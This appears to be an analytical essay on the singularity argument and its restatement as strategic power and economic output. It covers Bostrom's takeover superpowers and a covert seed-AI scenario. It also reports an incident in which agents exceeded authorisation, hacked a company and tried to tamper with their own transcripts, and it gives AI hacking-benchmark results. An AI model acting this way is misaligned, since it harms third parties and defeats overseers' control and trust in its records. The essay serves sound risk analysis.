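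Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious of the structural obstacles. His answer was the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers. In the version without intelligence, strict tracking between G and G′ has the same role. He argued that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He also pointed out that designers can see a promising kind of design some distance away and jump to it, so they need not move by small steps and get stuck on a local peak. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about what clever designers could do, and neither gives a rate.

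The second structural obstacle, being unable to build anything better than ourselves, is harder to dismiss than Chalmers allows, because he starts the series with "us" and no single person builds an AI system. If a large organisation builds a program that is better than any of its programmers, the program is not yet better than the organisation, and it may be unable to build its own successor alone. The starting value of G therefore has to measure the ability of the whole group of builders, not of an individual programmer.

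Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most likely to matter. Some are situational, such as disasters or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People may not want to build such systems, governments may ban them, or the systems themselves may decide that creating successors is not in their interests. When he raised a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not try one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such systems first. A single system that greatly values building better ones might overcome everyone else's reluctance, but Chalmers thought this would be inevitable only if such a system came first, because other advanced systems might otherwise be able to stop it.

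### Proofs and open-ended research in 2026

Correlation obstacles were hard to assess in 2010 because no machine could program well enough for anyone to see which other abilities came with that skill. Chalmers worried that a machine might get better at programming without gaining the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He called the question open, but guessed that enough abilities would go together to make any explosion interesting.

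The guess looks good for mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library ran their checks and declared full confidence in the proof.

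The proof is a good example of a level of H that needs no unit. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and Claude and Alpöge did it. Taking the logarithm of H does not change that. Because the proof is a very large program, it suggests that programming and mathematical reasoning are closely related in current systems, as Chalmers's example requires. But a human expert took part, so the proof is the joint work of a person and a machine. It also shows only that H has reached a certain level, not that Claude can build a better Claude, which the other premise requires.

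Other abilities have not kept pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They think AI will keep improving quickly and could transform society. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers argue that most tests of whether AI can improve itself use easily verified tasks, where progress has been rapid.

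The same division appears in the Riemann episode. A computer can check whether 17 million lines of Lean prove the theorem. Explaining why the argument works is a separate task, as News Made Clear noted the day after the release in *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026), and no program can check an explanation in the same way.

The gap is evidence of a correlation obstacle, since it means that one ability can rise steeply while others lag. Chalmers's weaker version of the link requires only that G bring the ability to create systems with H. This helps less than he hoped, because training a system at a task usually requires a way to score its attempts, and open-ended tasks are hard to score.

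The rejected papers bear even more directly on the structural premise. If better AI comes partly from open-ended research, then skill at it is part of G′, the ability to build better systems. A program that excels at writing code but chooses poor research questions could have a high G and a modest G′. Defenders can answer that much of AI development is also verifiable, because engineers can check whether a new training method produces a higher score at the same cost. That is a fair reply for improvements that can be tested this way, but it is weaker for deciding which methods are worth testing, or for noticing that the score no longer measures what the engineers wanted. The gap between programming and open-ended research may close as models improve, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations. For now, it suggests that programming ability alone is a poor candidate for G.

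### The replies of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 invited commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that fully endorsed a singularity and seven that fully rejected it, with the rest in between. He wrote that it was "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument might largely depend on it. Three of the exchanges still bear on the problem of scale.

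In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence designed by humans would be so centred on humans that it would distort what it was supposed to measure. Chalmers considered this the commentary's only concrete objection to his argument. He replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously important.

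The reply works for H, which Chalmers defined as something people care about, but not for G. Whether an ability helps a system build better systems is a fact about engineering, and an ability could matter a lot to people without having this effect. If human-centred tests don't measure whatever makes an AI good at designing AI, scores could rise while the feedback stalls, or stall while the feedback continues.

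The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture and the economy have been making humanity more capable for much longer. Hanson argued that these trends would eventually produce superintelligence, so the conclusion needed no special argument about machines that design machines. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would make people more intelligent than anyone today but not as far above us as we are above mice. He granted that economic and cultural growth might have produced a gap that large over the last 100,000 years, but saw no argument that it could do so again within centuries. Hanson did have such an argument. The growth of human capacities had already sped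 up dramatically with farming and again with industry, and he argued that it might do so again.

Chalmers was right that the date matters, but his calculation shows how little IQ can settle. IQ scores come from rankings of people, so we cannot use them to work out how many points separate a mouse from the most intelligent human, or whether 90 points fall short of that gap. Hanson's objection is also stronger against the argument without intelligence than against the original. If the conclusion is only that some abilities will eventually pass some high level, ordinary growth might be enough to make it true. Chalmers's version is distinctive for its mechanism, in which systems build better systems, and for the time limit of centuries that he added separately.

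The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the induction. He argued that an endless series of improvements need not lead to superintelligence, because the series approaches a limit if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the argument's definition of a successor, a machine whose intelligence exceeds its maker's by at least a fixed amount δ. Infinitely many gains of that size will pass any limit.

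Chalmers was correct as a point of logic, but the same machines can fit McDermott's description when scored 1, 1.5, 1.75 and Chalmers's when scored 1, 2, 4. Stipulating a fixed δ therefore does not settle the dispute unless someone says which scale it is on and why. Without the same information, McDermott's objection cannot show that the series stops short of anything important.

McDermott also challenged what Chalmers called extendible methods, meaning ways of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) claims, in its title and in an informally stated theorem, that no such methods exist unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is a famous open question in computer science. If it were true, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, but most experts think it is false. Chalmers replied to McDermott's commentary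 that he uses extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that a small finite extension is enough for that. After that, more intelligent systems would invent new methods.

The reply seems right, and it covers the theorem too. P ≠ NP would mean that no program, however intelligent, can quickly solve every case of certain problems. People can't either, but a machine could still be much better than people at the cases that come up when designing AI.

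Chalmers offered McDermott a fallback that did not depend on better algorithms. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and thought it would be as far above us as a human is above a dog, if not a mouse. The example replaces intelligence with the number of thinkers and their speed, which increases about 158 million times when five years become one second. These quantities have real units, but using them also brings back the limits on speed. The original project had to build reactors and enrichment plants, and faster thinking would not have done the construction work. The example also led Chalmers to concede to Hutter that the boundary between a gain in speed and a gain in intelligence is not easy to draw. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which of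 them counts as an increase in intelligence.

The reply ends its discussion of the argument with a parody suggested by a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". In Chalmers's terms, G is teaching ability and G′ is the ability of the best teacher that someone can train. The argument has the same form, but almost nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers suspected that it breaks down because training a 10 percent better teacher takes more than a 10 percent better trainer, and because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what any teacher can do. AI designers can enlarge the "brain", so their case may be different. The parody still shows that the form of the argument does not support the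 conclusion, and that all the support has to come from evidence that a particular G strictly tracks its G′.

### Turing and the average human

As his one piece of evidence, Chalmers suggested that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design capacity, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This comparison has the right form for strict tracking, which requires comparing two systems and what each can build.

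In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that the Turing example covers a single point. Even if returns to design ability were more than proportional in the 1940s, when the field was new and the easiest discoveries were still available, they might not be after many rounds of improvement. The argument needs proportionality to last. With δ at 1.1, it must last 49 generations for G to grow a hundredfold, and the Turing example covers one at most.

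Thorstad also objects that Chalmers changes terms. Chalmers set out to defend a claim about intelligence, but the example is about design capacity, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could reply that the argument no longer needs intelligence, so G can simply be design capacity. Thorstad argues that the example would then fail because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's design of the computer might be evidence that the difference was very large.

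Both criticisms hold, and the formal definitions make them more precise. If early computers could not design machines, then nobody had built a system with more G than its designers, and the condition for starting the series was not met. To call the gap between Turing and other people small, we need a measure of design capacity that does not depend on what they designed. Judged by results, the gap is large, because Turing designed a computer and the others did not. It might be small on another measure, such as a test of mathematical ability, but that test may not measure G. Chalmers needs a measure on which the designers are close together and the designs far apart, and the example gives no reason to prefer such a measure.

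The objection about Turing's machines has weakened because AI systems now write programs, and so have some of the ability that their makers used to build them. An updated example could compare two teams of AI builders by what their systems can build, though the problem of measuring the builders would remain. Thorstad's criticism removes the evidence for proportionality but does not show that proportionality is false.

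As evidence against Chalmers's thesis, Thorstad cites scaling laws in a footnote. These are formulas that predict how an AI model's error falls as its makers use more data, computing power or internal parameters. He observes that the best-known ones show less than the proportional improvement that Chalmers needs. But these formulas relate a model's error to the resources used to train it, while Chalmers's thesis relates the skill of a designer to the skill of what it designs. A better designer might get more out of the same resources. Error can also be rescaled, so "less than proportional" depends on taking the usual numbers for error as the right ones for ability.

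## From 2014: restating the claim as strategic power

Chalmers let H be any ability that people care about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) focused on the power to take control of the world and asked what a machine would have to be able to do to get that power.

The book first defines a superintelligence much as Good did, as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Bostrom calls this "still quite vague" and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter than humans by at least as much as humans are smarter than elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

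Speed and the number of minds can be measured in units, but quality, which is probably the most capable form of superintelligence, has no unit. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. But he doubts that numbers can always replace quality, and asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

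There may be no definite order among the three forms of superintelligence in what each can do directly, so Bostrom compares their indirect reach, which includes whatever a system could eventually do by building other systems. Any of the three could in time create the other two, so their indirect reach is equal. This comparison needs no scale of intelligence. But if people can eventually build a superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach, as Bostrom acknowledges, so the comparison doesn't distinguish them from superintelligences. The remaining difference is time, since any of the three forms could create the others sooner than we could create the first.

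### Six superpowers in place of a score

Bostrom rejects IQ scores and chess-style Elo ratings as measures of a machine's ability, though he says they would be convenient. Elo ratings predict how likely a player is to win at chess, which is not what concerns people worried about superintelligence. IQ scores are informative about people because we have data on how they correlate with other outcomes. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in demanding jobs. But if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions and lack the general intelligence of a normal adult.

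Bostrom's objection, that scores fail the reach test, is different from Walsh's. Even if IQ had a true zero and a unit, so that 6,455 meant 50 times as much intelligence as 129, we still could not tell from the score whether the machine could run a company or break into a bank. Bostrom expects better tests of machine ability to have the same problem. They might help AI developers but would not show what a superhuman score means in practice.

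So he lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at one of them. The table gives the skills each task involves and a way it could lead to better AI.

| Superpower | Skills | A route to better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | The system improves itself |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | It gets researchers to work on improving it |
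| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | It recruits human helpers |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | It takes over other people's computers |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | It designs better computers |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | It buys hardware |

"Sufficiently" here means well enough to accomplish particular feats, such as overcoming intelligent opposition, persuading a gatekeeper to connect an isolated machine to the internet, or taking control of military robots. Bostrom thought building a machine with any one superpower was probably as hard as building general AI. He allowed for exceptions, such as an engineering program that can invent superb molecular machines but do nothing else.

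### Being far enough ahead

Power matters mostly in relation to the power of others. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without opponents would not need great ability. Above some threshold, a patient system could develop whatever technology it lacked and eventually colonise a large part of the accessible universe. A superintelligence with opponents has to be ahead of them. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project that used its lead to dominate the world would form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

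The claim that someone will gain a decisive strategic advantage passes the scale test, because rescaling power does not change whether one project can disable all its rivals. The claim does not require a full ranking of power either. If one army would beat a second, the second would beat a third, and the third would beat the first, the three cannot be ranked by strength, but a fourth army could still beat all three at once.

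The contest also removes much of the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise. We don't need a formula to weigh persuasion against hacking, because the outcome depends on which abilities matter against these opponents. But we may not know the outcome until the contest takes place, and it could be different against other opponents.

How large a lead a project needs to be the single winner depends on how long machines take to go from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six military and space technologies and found that they were, very roughly, 49 months apart on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Leads like these would almost guarantee a single winner if the transition happened within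 days, but if it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

For the cases in between, Bostrom gives an example in which the transition takes a year. A project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the leader finishes three months before its rival even reaches the crossover. Other leads give different results on the same assumptions:

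| Leader's head start | Month in which the follower reaches the crossover | Month in which the follower finishes | Follower's position when the leader finishes, in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 13 | Two months past the crossover |
| 4 months | 13 | 16 | One month short of it |
| 6 months | 15 | 18 | Three months short of it |
| 49 months | 58 | 61 | Not yet at human level |

In every row, the follower finishes as many months behind as it started. But the leader could do more with that lead by the end, because it spends those months with abilities the follower does not yet have. We can therefore state the claim without measuring intelligence, by asking whether the leader can disable its rivals within that many months. A month might be enough to break into their computers, but it is not much time to build factories.

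### A lead without an explosion

Only the first of the six superpowers, intelligence amplification, directly improves the abilities that produce it. It corresponds to Chalmers's G, and the other five are versions of H. Bostrom says that a system with enough skill at intelligence amplification could acquire the rest, including empathy and political acumen, by designing new modules for itself. This is Chalmers's claim that H follows G, which had no more evidence behind it in 2014 than in 2010.

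The other five abilities can support growth only by bringing in resources, and such growth can run out. A hacker can take over more computers only until none worth taking are left. Power over rivals also has a ceiling, since an actor that already dominates everyone can't dominate them twice as much. It therefore makes little sense to speak of power growing forever, and Bostrom's claim is better understood as being about an event, in which one actor gains a decisive lead. He still needs an explosion to produce that lead, and to explain it he returns to treating intelligence as a quantity, with an equation for its rate of growth. Thorstad disputes the equation's assumptions.

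The order of events in the book's takeover scenario shows this dependence. In the first phase, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. In the second, it becomes better than they are at AI design, and an intelligence explosion follows. The claims about power come only in the last two phases, when the system plans in secret, gathers money and computing power, and finally acts openly.

History has examples of large leads that arose without an intelligence explosion and did not require one side to be more intelligent than the other. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and, Bostrom thinks, may have had a decisive military advantage for some time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike to keep it. The project that built the bomb employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly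 builders and plant operators, and the bombs could not be used to design better ones. A few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of steel, horses, local allies, hostages and unplanned epidemics.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without giving any project a decisive lead, if several projects went through one close enough together that none could dominate the others. Because either can happen without the other, evidence for a decisive lead is not evidence for the singularity hypothesis.

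The American case also shows that a lead need not end in domination. In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under an international agency, a proposal known as the Baruch Plan, and Stalin rejected it. Bostrom writes that people who could seize power may hold back because they are averse to gambling everything, follow moral rules, or are unsure of the outcome. The attempt may also kill an appalling number of people and cost an appalling amount of money. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can take power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can exclude the remaining twenty-five. Bostrom argues that a unified artificial agent might have none of these inhibitions, but that is a claim about its motives and internal unity, which measuring its strength would not reveal.

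World domination would be a break in history, so the restated claim passes the reach test almost by definition. The difficulty is now in showing that a system could achieve it. Bostrom mainly argues that humans dominate the planet because of slightly better brains, though he also says this advantage works through culture, which accumulates knowledge over many generations.

Bostrom also describes a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out which DNA sequences would produce proteins with useful functions, emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and gets someone, by payment or trickery, to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that builds better ones. Bostrom concludes that the power of a superintelligence "resides in its brain, not its hands". Programs have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, which was the hard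 intellectual problem in the first step, but nobody has made the molecular machine. If chemistry doesn't allow such a mixture to work, a plan that depends on it gives an AI no power.

### Thorstad's three hurdles

If power is what matters, the argument may not need superpowers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made such an argument in 2021. As Thorstad describes it, Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more mundane abilities: hacking, financial resources, coordination, social influence and the destructive capacity that comes with access to weapons. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems with these abilities could permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

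Nothing on this list requires a machine that improves itself. People have taken over countries with money, followers and weapons. We can measure money in dollars and list the computer systems that an AI has broken into, but we can't add these into a total because nobody can say how many dollars a hacked power grid is worth. Each ability can also help in getting the others. Stolen money can pay for influence, and influence can get someone into a weapons depot. This feedback among kinds of power does not produce better AI unless someone spends the proceeds on research.

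Thorstad commends attempts to argue for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of our potential) without the singularity hypothesis. But he says they face three hurdles that Bostrom's argument did not.

The first difficulty is showing that one actor, a singleton, would become dominant. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and everyone else has time to learn and react, so a singleton is less likely. One reply is that people could lose control without a singleton, provided that many AI systems cooperated with each other more than with us. Carlsmith's inclusion of coordination matters for this reply.

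A recent incident makes that kind of cooperation less hypothetical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They combined two of Carlsmith's abilities, hacking and coordination, without any single agent in charge. But they went to these extremes to complete tests they had been given, which is very different from jointly seeking power. The incident is good evidence that separate agents can cooperate against their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they could keep cooperating against determined opposition.

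The second hurdle is sufficient capability. Causing a financial disaster or misfiring a weapon would not end human control of the future. Thorstad points to growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This is a strong objection to extinction scenarios but a weaker one to conquest scenarios, because conquerors need enough people to obey them and seldom need to kill most of a population.

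The need for other people's obedience has also limited every ruler so far. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation anyone needs to seize or keep power. This gives Carlsmith's supporters a mechanism, but only a general one. Thorstad demanded a detailed account of how hacking, money and influence lead to permanent disempowerment. The argument from automation does not cover the earlier steps, when soldiers and officials are still needed.

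The third hurdle is urgency. If the danger is distant, safety research based on today's systems may be useless, just as techniques for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be useless for modern neural networks. Later generations may also be richer and better informed. But a system that improves steadily could cross a dangerous threshold next year, while an intelligence explosion might not start for a century. Dropping the singularity hypothesis removes a reason to expect a sudden jump, but it doesn't establish how far today's systems are from the threshold. Thorstad could answer that the diminishing returns that prevent an explosion also delay smaller advances. That is reasonable, but urgency then depends on evidence about how fast particular abilities are improving, and such evidence now exists for at least one of them.

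### Power from tools, and who has them

Restating the claim in terms of power can also make it look less alarming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence is badly defined, especially across species, and that the effects of AI depend instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than people had ten thousand years ago, with almost the same biology, because we have better knowledge and tools.

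On this view, AI is one more tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and the power it provides goes to its users. An AI system should therefore be compared with people who have AI themselves, because comparing it with an unaided human brain exaggerates its advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that abilities will stop improving. They separate two steps, from greater capability to greater power and from greater power to a loss of human control. They think society can intervene at the first step by limiting what AI systems are allowed and able to do.

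They also expect the first step to be slow. Inventing a new AI method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds, and large economic and social effects should take decades. They conclude that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

If power is relative, the right baseline is people with tools, which Bostrom's mouse and beetle comparisons leave out. But Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also assumes that the tools spread widely enough for users to keep each other in check. A technology such as the nuclear bomb can remain an ordinary tool in their sense and still give one user control over the rest.

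This is central to one of the three worries Chan and colleagues have about an intelligence explosion, by which they mean AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan and colleagues argue that governments, companies and the people inside them can restrain each other only as long as nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state with a modest lead in military research or operations could use an explosion to make that lead decisive, for example in cyberspace. Its rivals might see this coming and threaten or attack first. People with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

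The argument requires an actor that wins when the others try to stop it, and it can be made without the phrase "vastly out-think", which sounds like a return to a scale of intelligence. The modest lead is the important part because it means nobody has to start with anything like superpowers. In Bostrom's example, too, a six-month lead became decisive only because the transition was so quick. If the explosion doesn't happen, the lead may remain modest, so Chan and colleagues, unlike Carlsmith, rely on fast growth, which they measure in time.

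They also list reasons why power might stay dispersed. Capabilities may spread to other actors. In fields where defence is easier than attack, gains in ability could even make the world more stable. Scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation take time however capable the AI is. AI may also become superhuman in narrow areas such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society longer to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these reasons, and the two papers differ mostly on how much can happen before a leader's tools reach everyone else.

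There is some evidence on how long that takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, compared the hacking ability of leading models that anyone can download with that of the best closed ones. The downloadable GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion, at least in software, where copying needs no factories. But the gap is also close to the six-month lead in Bostrom's example, which he considered potentially decisive, so it is reassuring only if a leader can't do much in that time. The institute added that its comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will match the jumps that closed models made after February 2026.

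### Hacking as a measurable part of power

Hacking is the one item on both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists that testers can now measure directly. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can break in and take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. The Institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

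The Institute then built harder networks. In December it reported on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

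No rescaling can change a result like this, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't, and the time and cost have ordinary units. Such results also answer part of Thorstad's point about urgency, at least for this ability, because within eight months the Institute's tests went from a first success on an easy network to reliable success on its hardest. But the test only shows whether a model succeeds, so once a model succeeds every time, the Institute has to build another network to see any further progress.

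Time horizons do not run out in this way, but their growth rates are less stable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate that leading models' time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80 percent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the Institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Both the estimates and the models changed in that time, and the February figure assumed a fixed limit on how much text a model could process. The Institute later found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. An hour of a skilled person's time is a good unit, but the speed of progress measured in it depends on how much computing the testers allow.

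OpenAI's safety framework defines its threshold for danger by a feat instead of a rate. It classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. This resembles Bostrom's definition of a superpower and has the same weakness. Whether a system is "well-protected" depends on its defenders, so a model could stop meeting the standard without getting any worse if the defenders improved.

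The Zero Energy test leaves out the defenders. OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes. So the test measures ability against a fixed target, which is only half of power in Bostrom's sense. Real defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity because both can move at the speed of software. A closer test of strategic power would pit the newest model against a network defended by a model four to seven months older.

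## From 2018: restating the claim as economic output and share of tasks

World output is easier to track than strategic power, which is hard to observe until somebody uses it. Statisticians publish estimates of output every year, and because it is measured in money, it has a zero and a unit, which intelligence lacks. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used output to restate a dispute about "takeoff", the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence.

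### How fast the world economy doubles

Bostrom classified a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. But AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous, so it is unclear when to start or stop measuring. Under Christiano's definition, which needs only economic statistics, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

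Output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year. Suppose that growth is 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent in four successive years and 100 percent in the fifth. Output rises 2.6-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3 percent for four years and then jumps to 100 percent, output rises only 13 percent before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff in this sense includes a year in which the world economy doubles, so anyone who expects one still expects a break in history.

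Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to build, though he regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A slightly worse general AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world would already be changing quickly before the most powerful systems arrived. He thought the best argument against his view was the comparison of chimpanzees with humans. If the slightly worse AI is like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next version would seem to come from nowhere. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making scientific progress, whereas AI developers will be trying to make each system useful.

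This argument requires ranking systems from worse to better, but not measuring how intelligent each one is. It uses output instead, and to measure output, statisticians have to decide how to add up different goods. Suppose that people spend half their income on software and half on housing, and always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes software ten times cheaper, their income buys 1.8 times as much of both. If AI makes software ten thousand times cheaper, it buys almost twice as much. The thousandfold difference in the price of software has little effect on output, because housing limits the total.

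### Losing control before output moves

Christiano treated output as a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that output might respond too late. He cared most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and follow them after different delays, so the claim that they will arrive together needs an argument.

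Kokotajlo gave several ways in which humans could lose control to AI before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to replace many workers, so it must cost less than they do, and companies have to design products and build factories. Meanwhile, a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. If only a small group of researchers is warning about the AI, it could win just by persuading officials to ignore them. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it never raises output.

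Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still roughly followed its ancient trend, and its growth picked up only around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and conquest is a special case because it moves wealth from one owner to another without necessarily adding to the total. But for the same reason, the example counts against using world output to measure who is in control.

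Kokotajlo wanted to define slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. By this definition, takeoff is slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, the AI systems are diverse, many people are worried, progress is spread over many projects, and the world is already strange. This definition and Christiano's can classify the same events differently. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's definition would class this as a slow takeoff, although the loss of control came suddenly.

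None of the five conditions has a unit, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. He preferred a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. He also allowed that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. If he is right, faster growth in output may still be a sign of an intelligence explosion, but its absence is weak evidence that nothing dangerous is happening.

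### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, Tom Davidson considered defining takeoff as the number of years economic growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent. He noted that bottlenecks might keep output from responding even if AI's abilities grew explosively. So he asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them.

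A cognitive task, in Davidson's sense, is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out what is wrong with a pipe, but not physically fixing it. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the task. The share depends on what AI could do, so slow adoption by companies does not lower it.

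Davidson admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so AI that automated a fifth of their work would add roughly $10 trillion a year. In 2023 he thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of it.

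His estimate divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it) developers need to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. If only human investment drove progress, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, which gives eight years. Refining the calculation changed the answer several times:

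| What the estimate takes into account | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a rough calculation | 8 |
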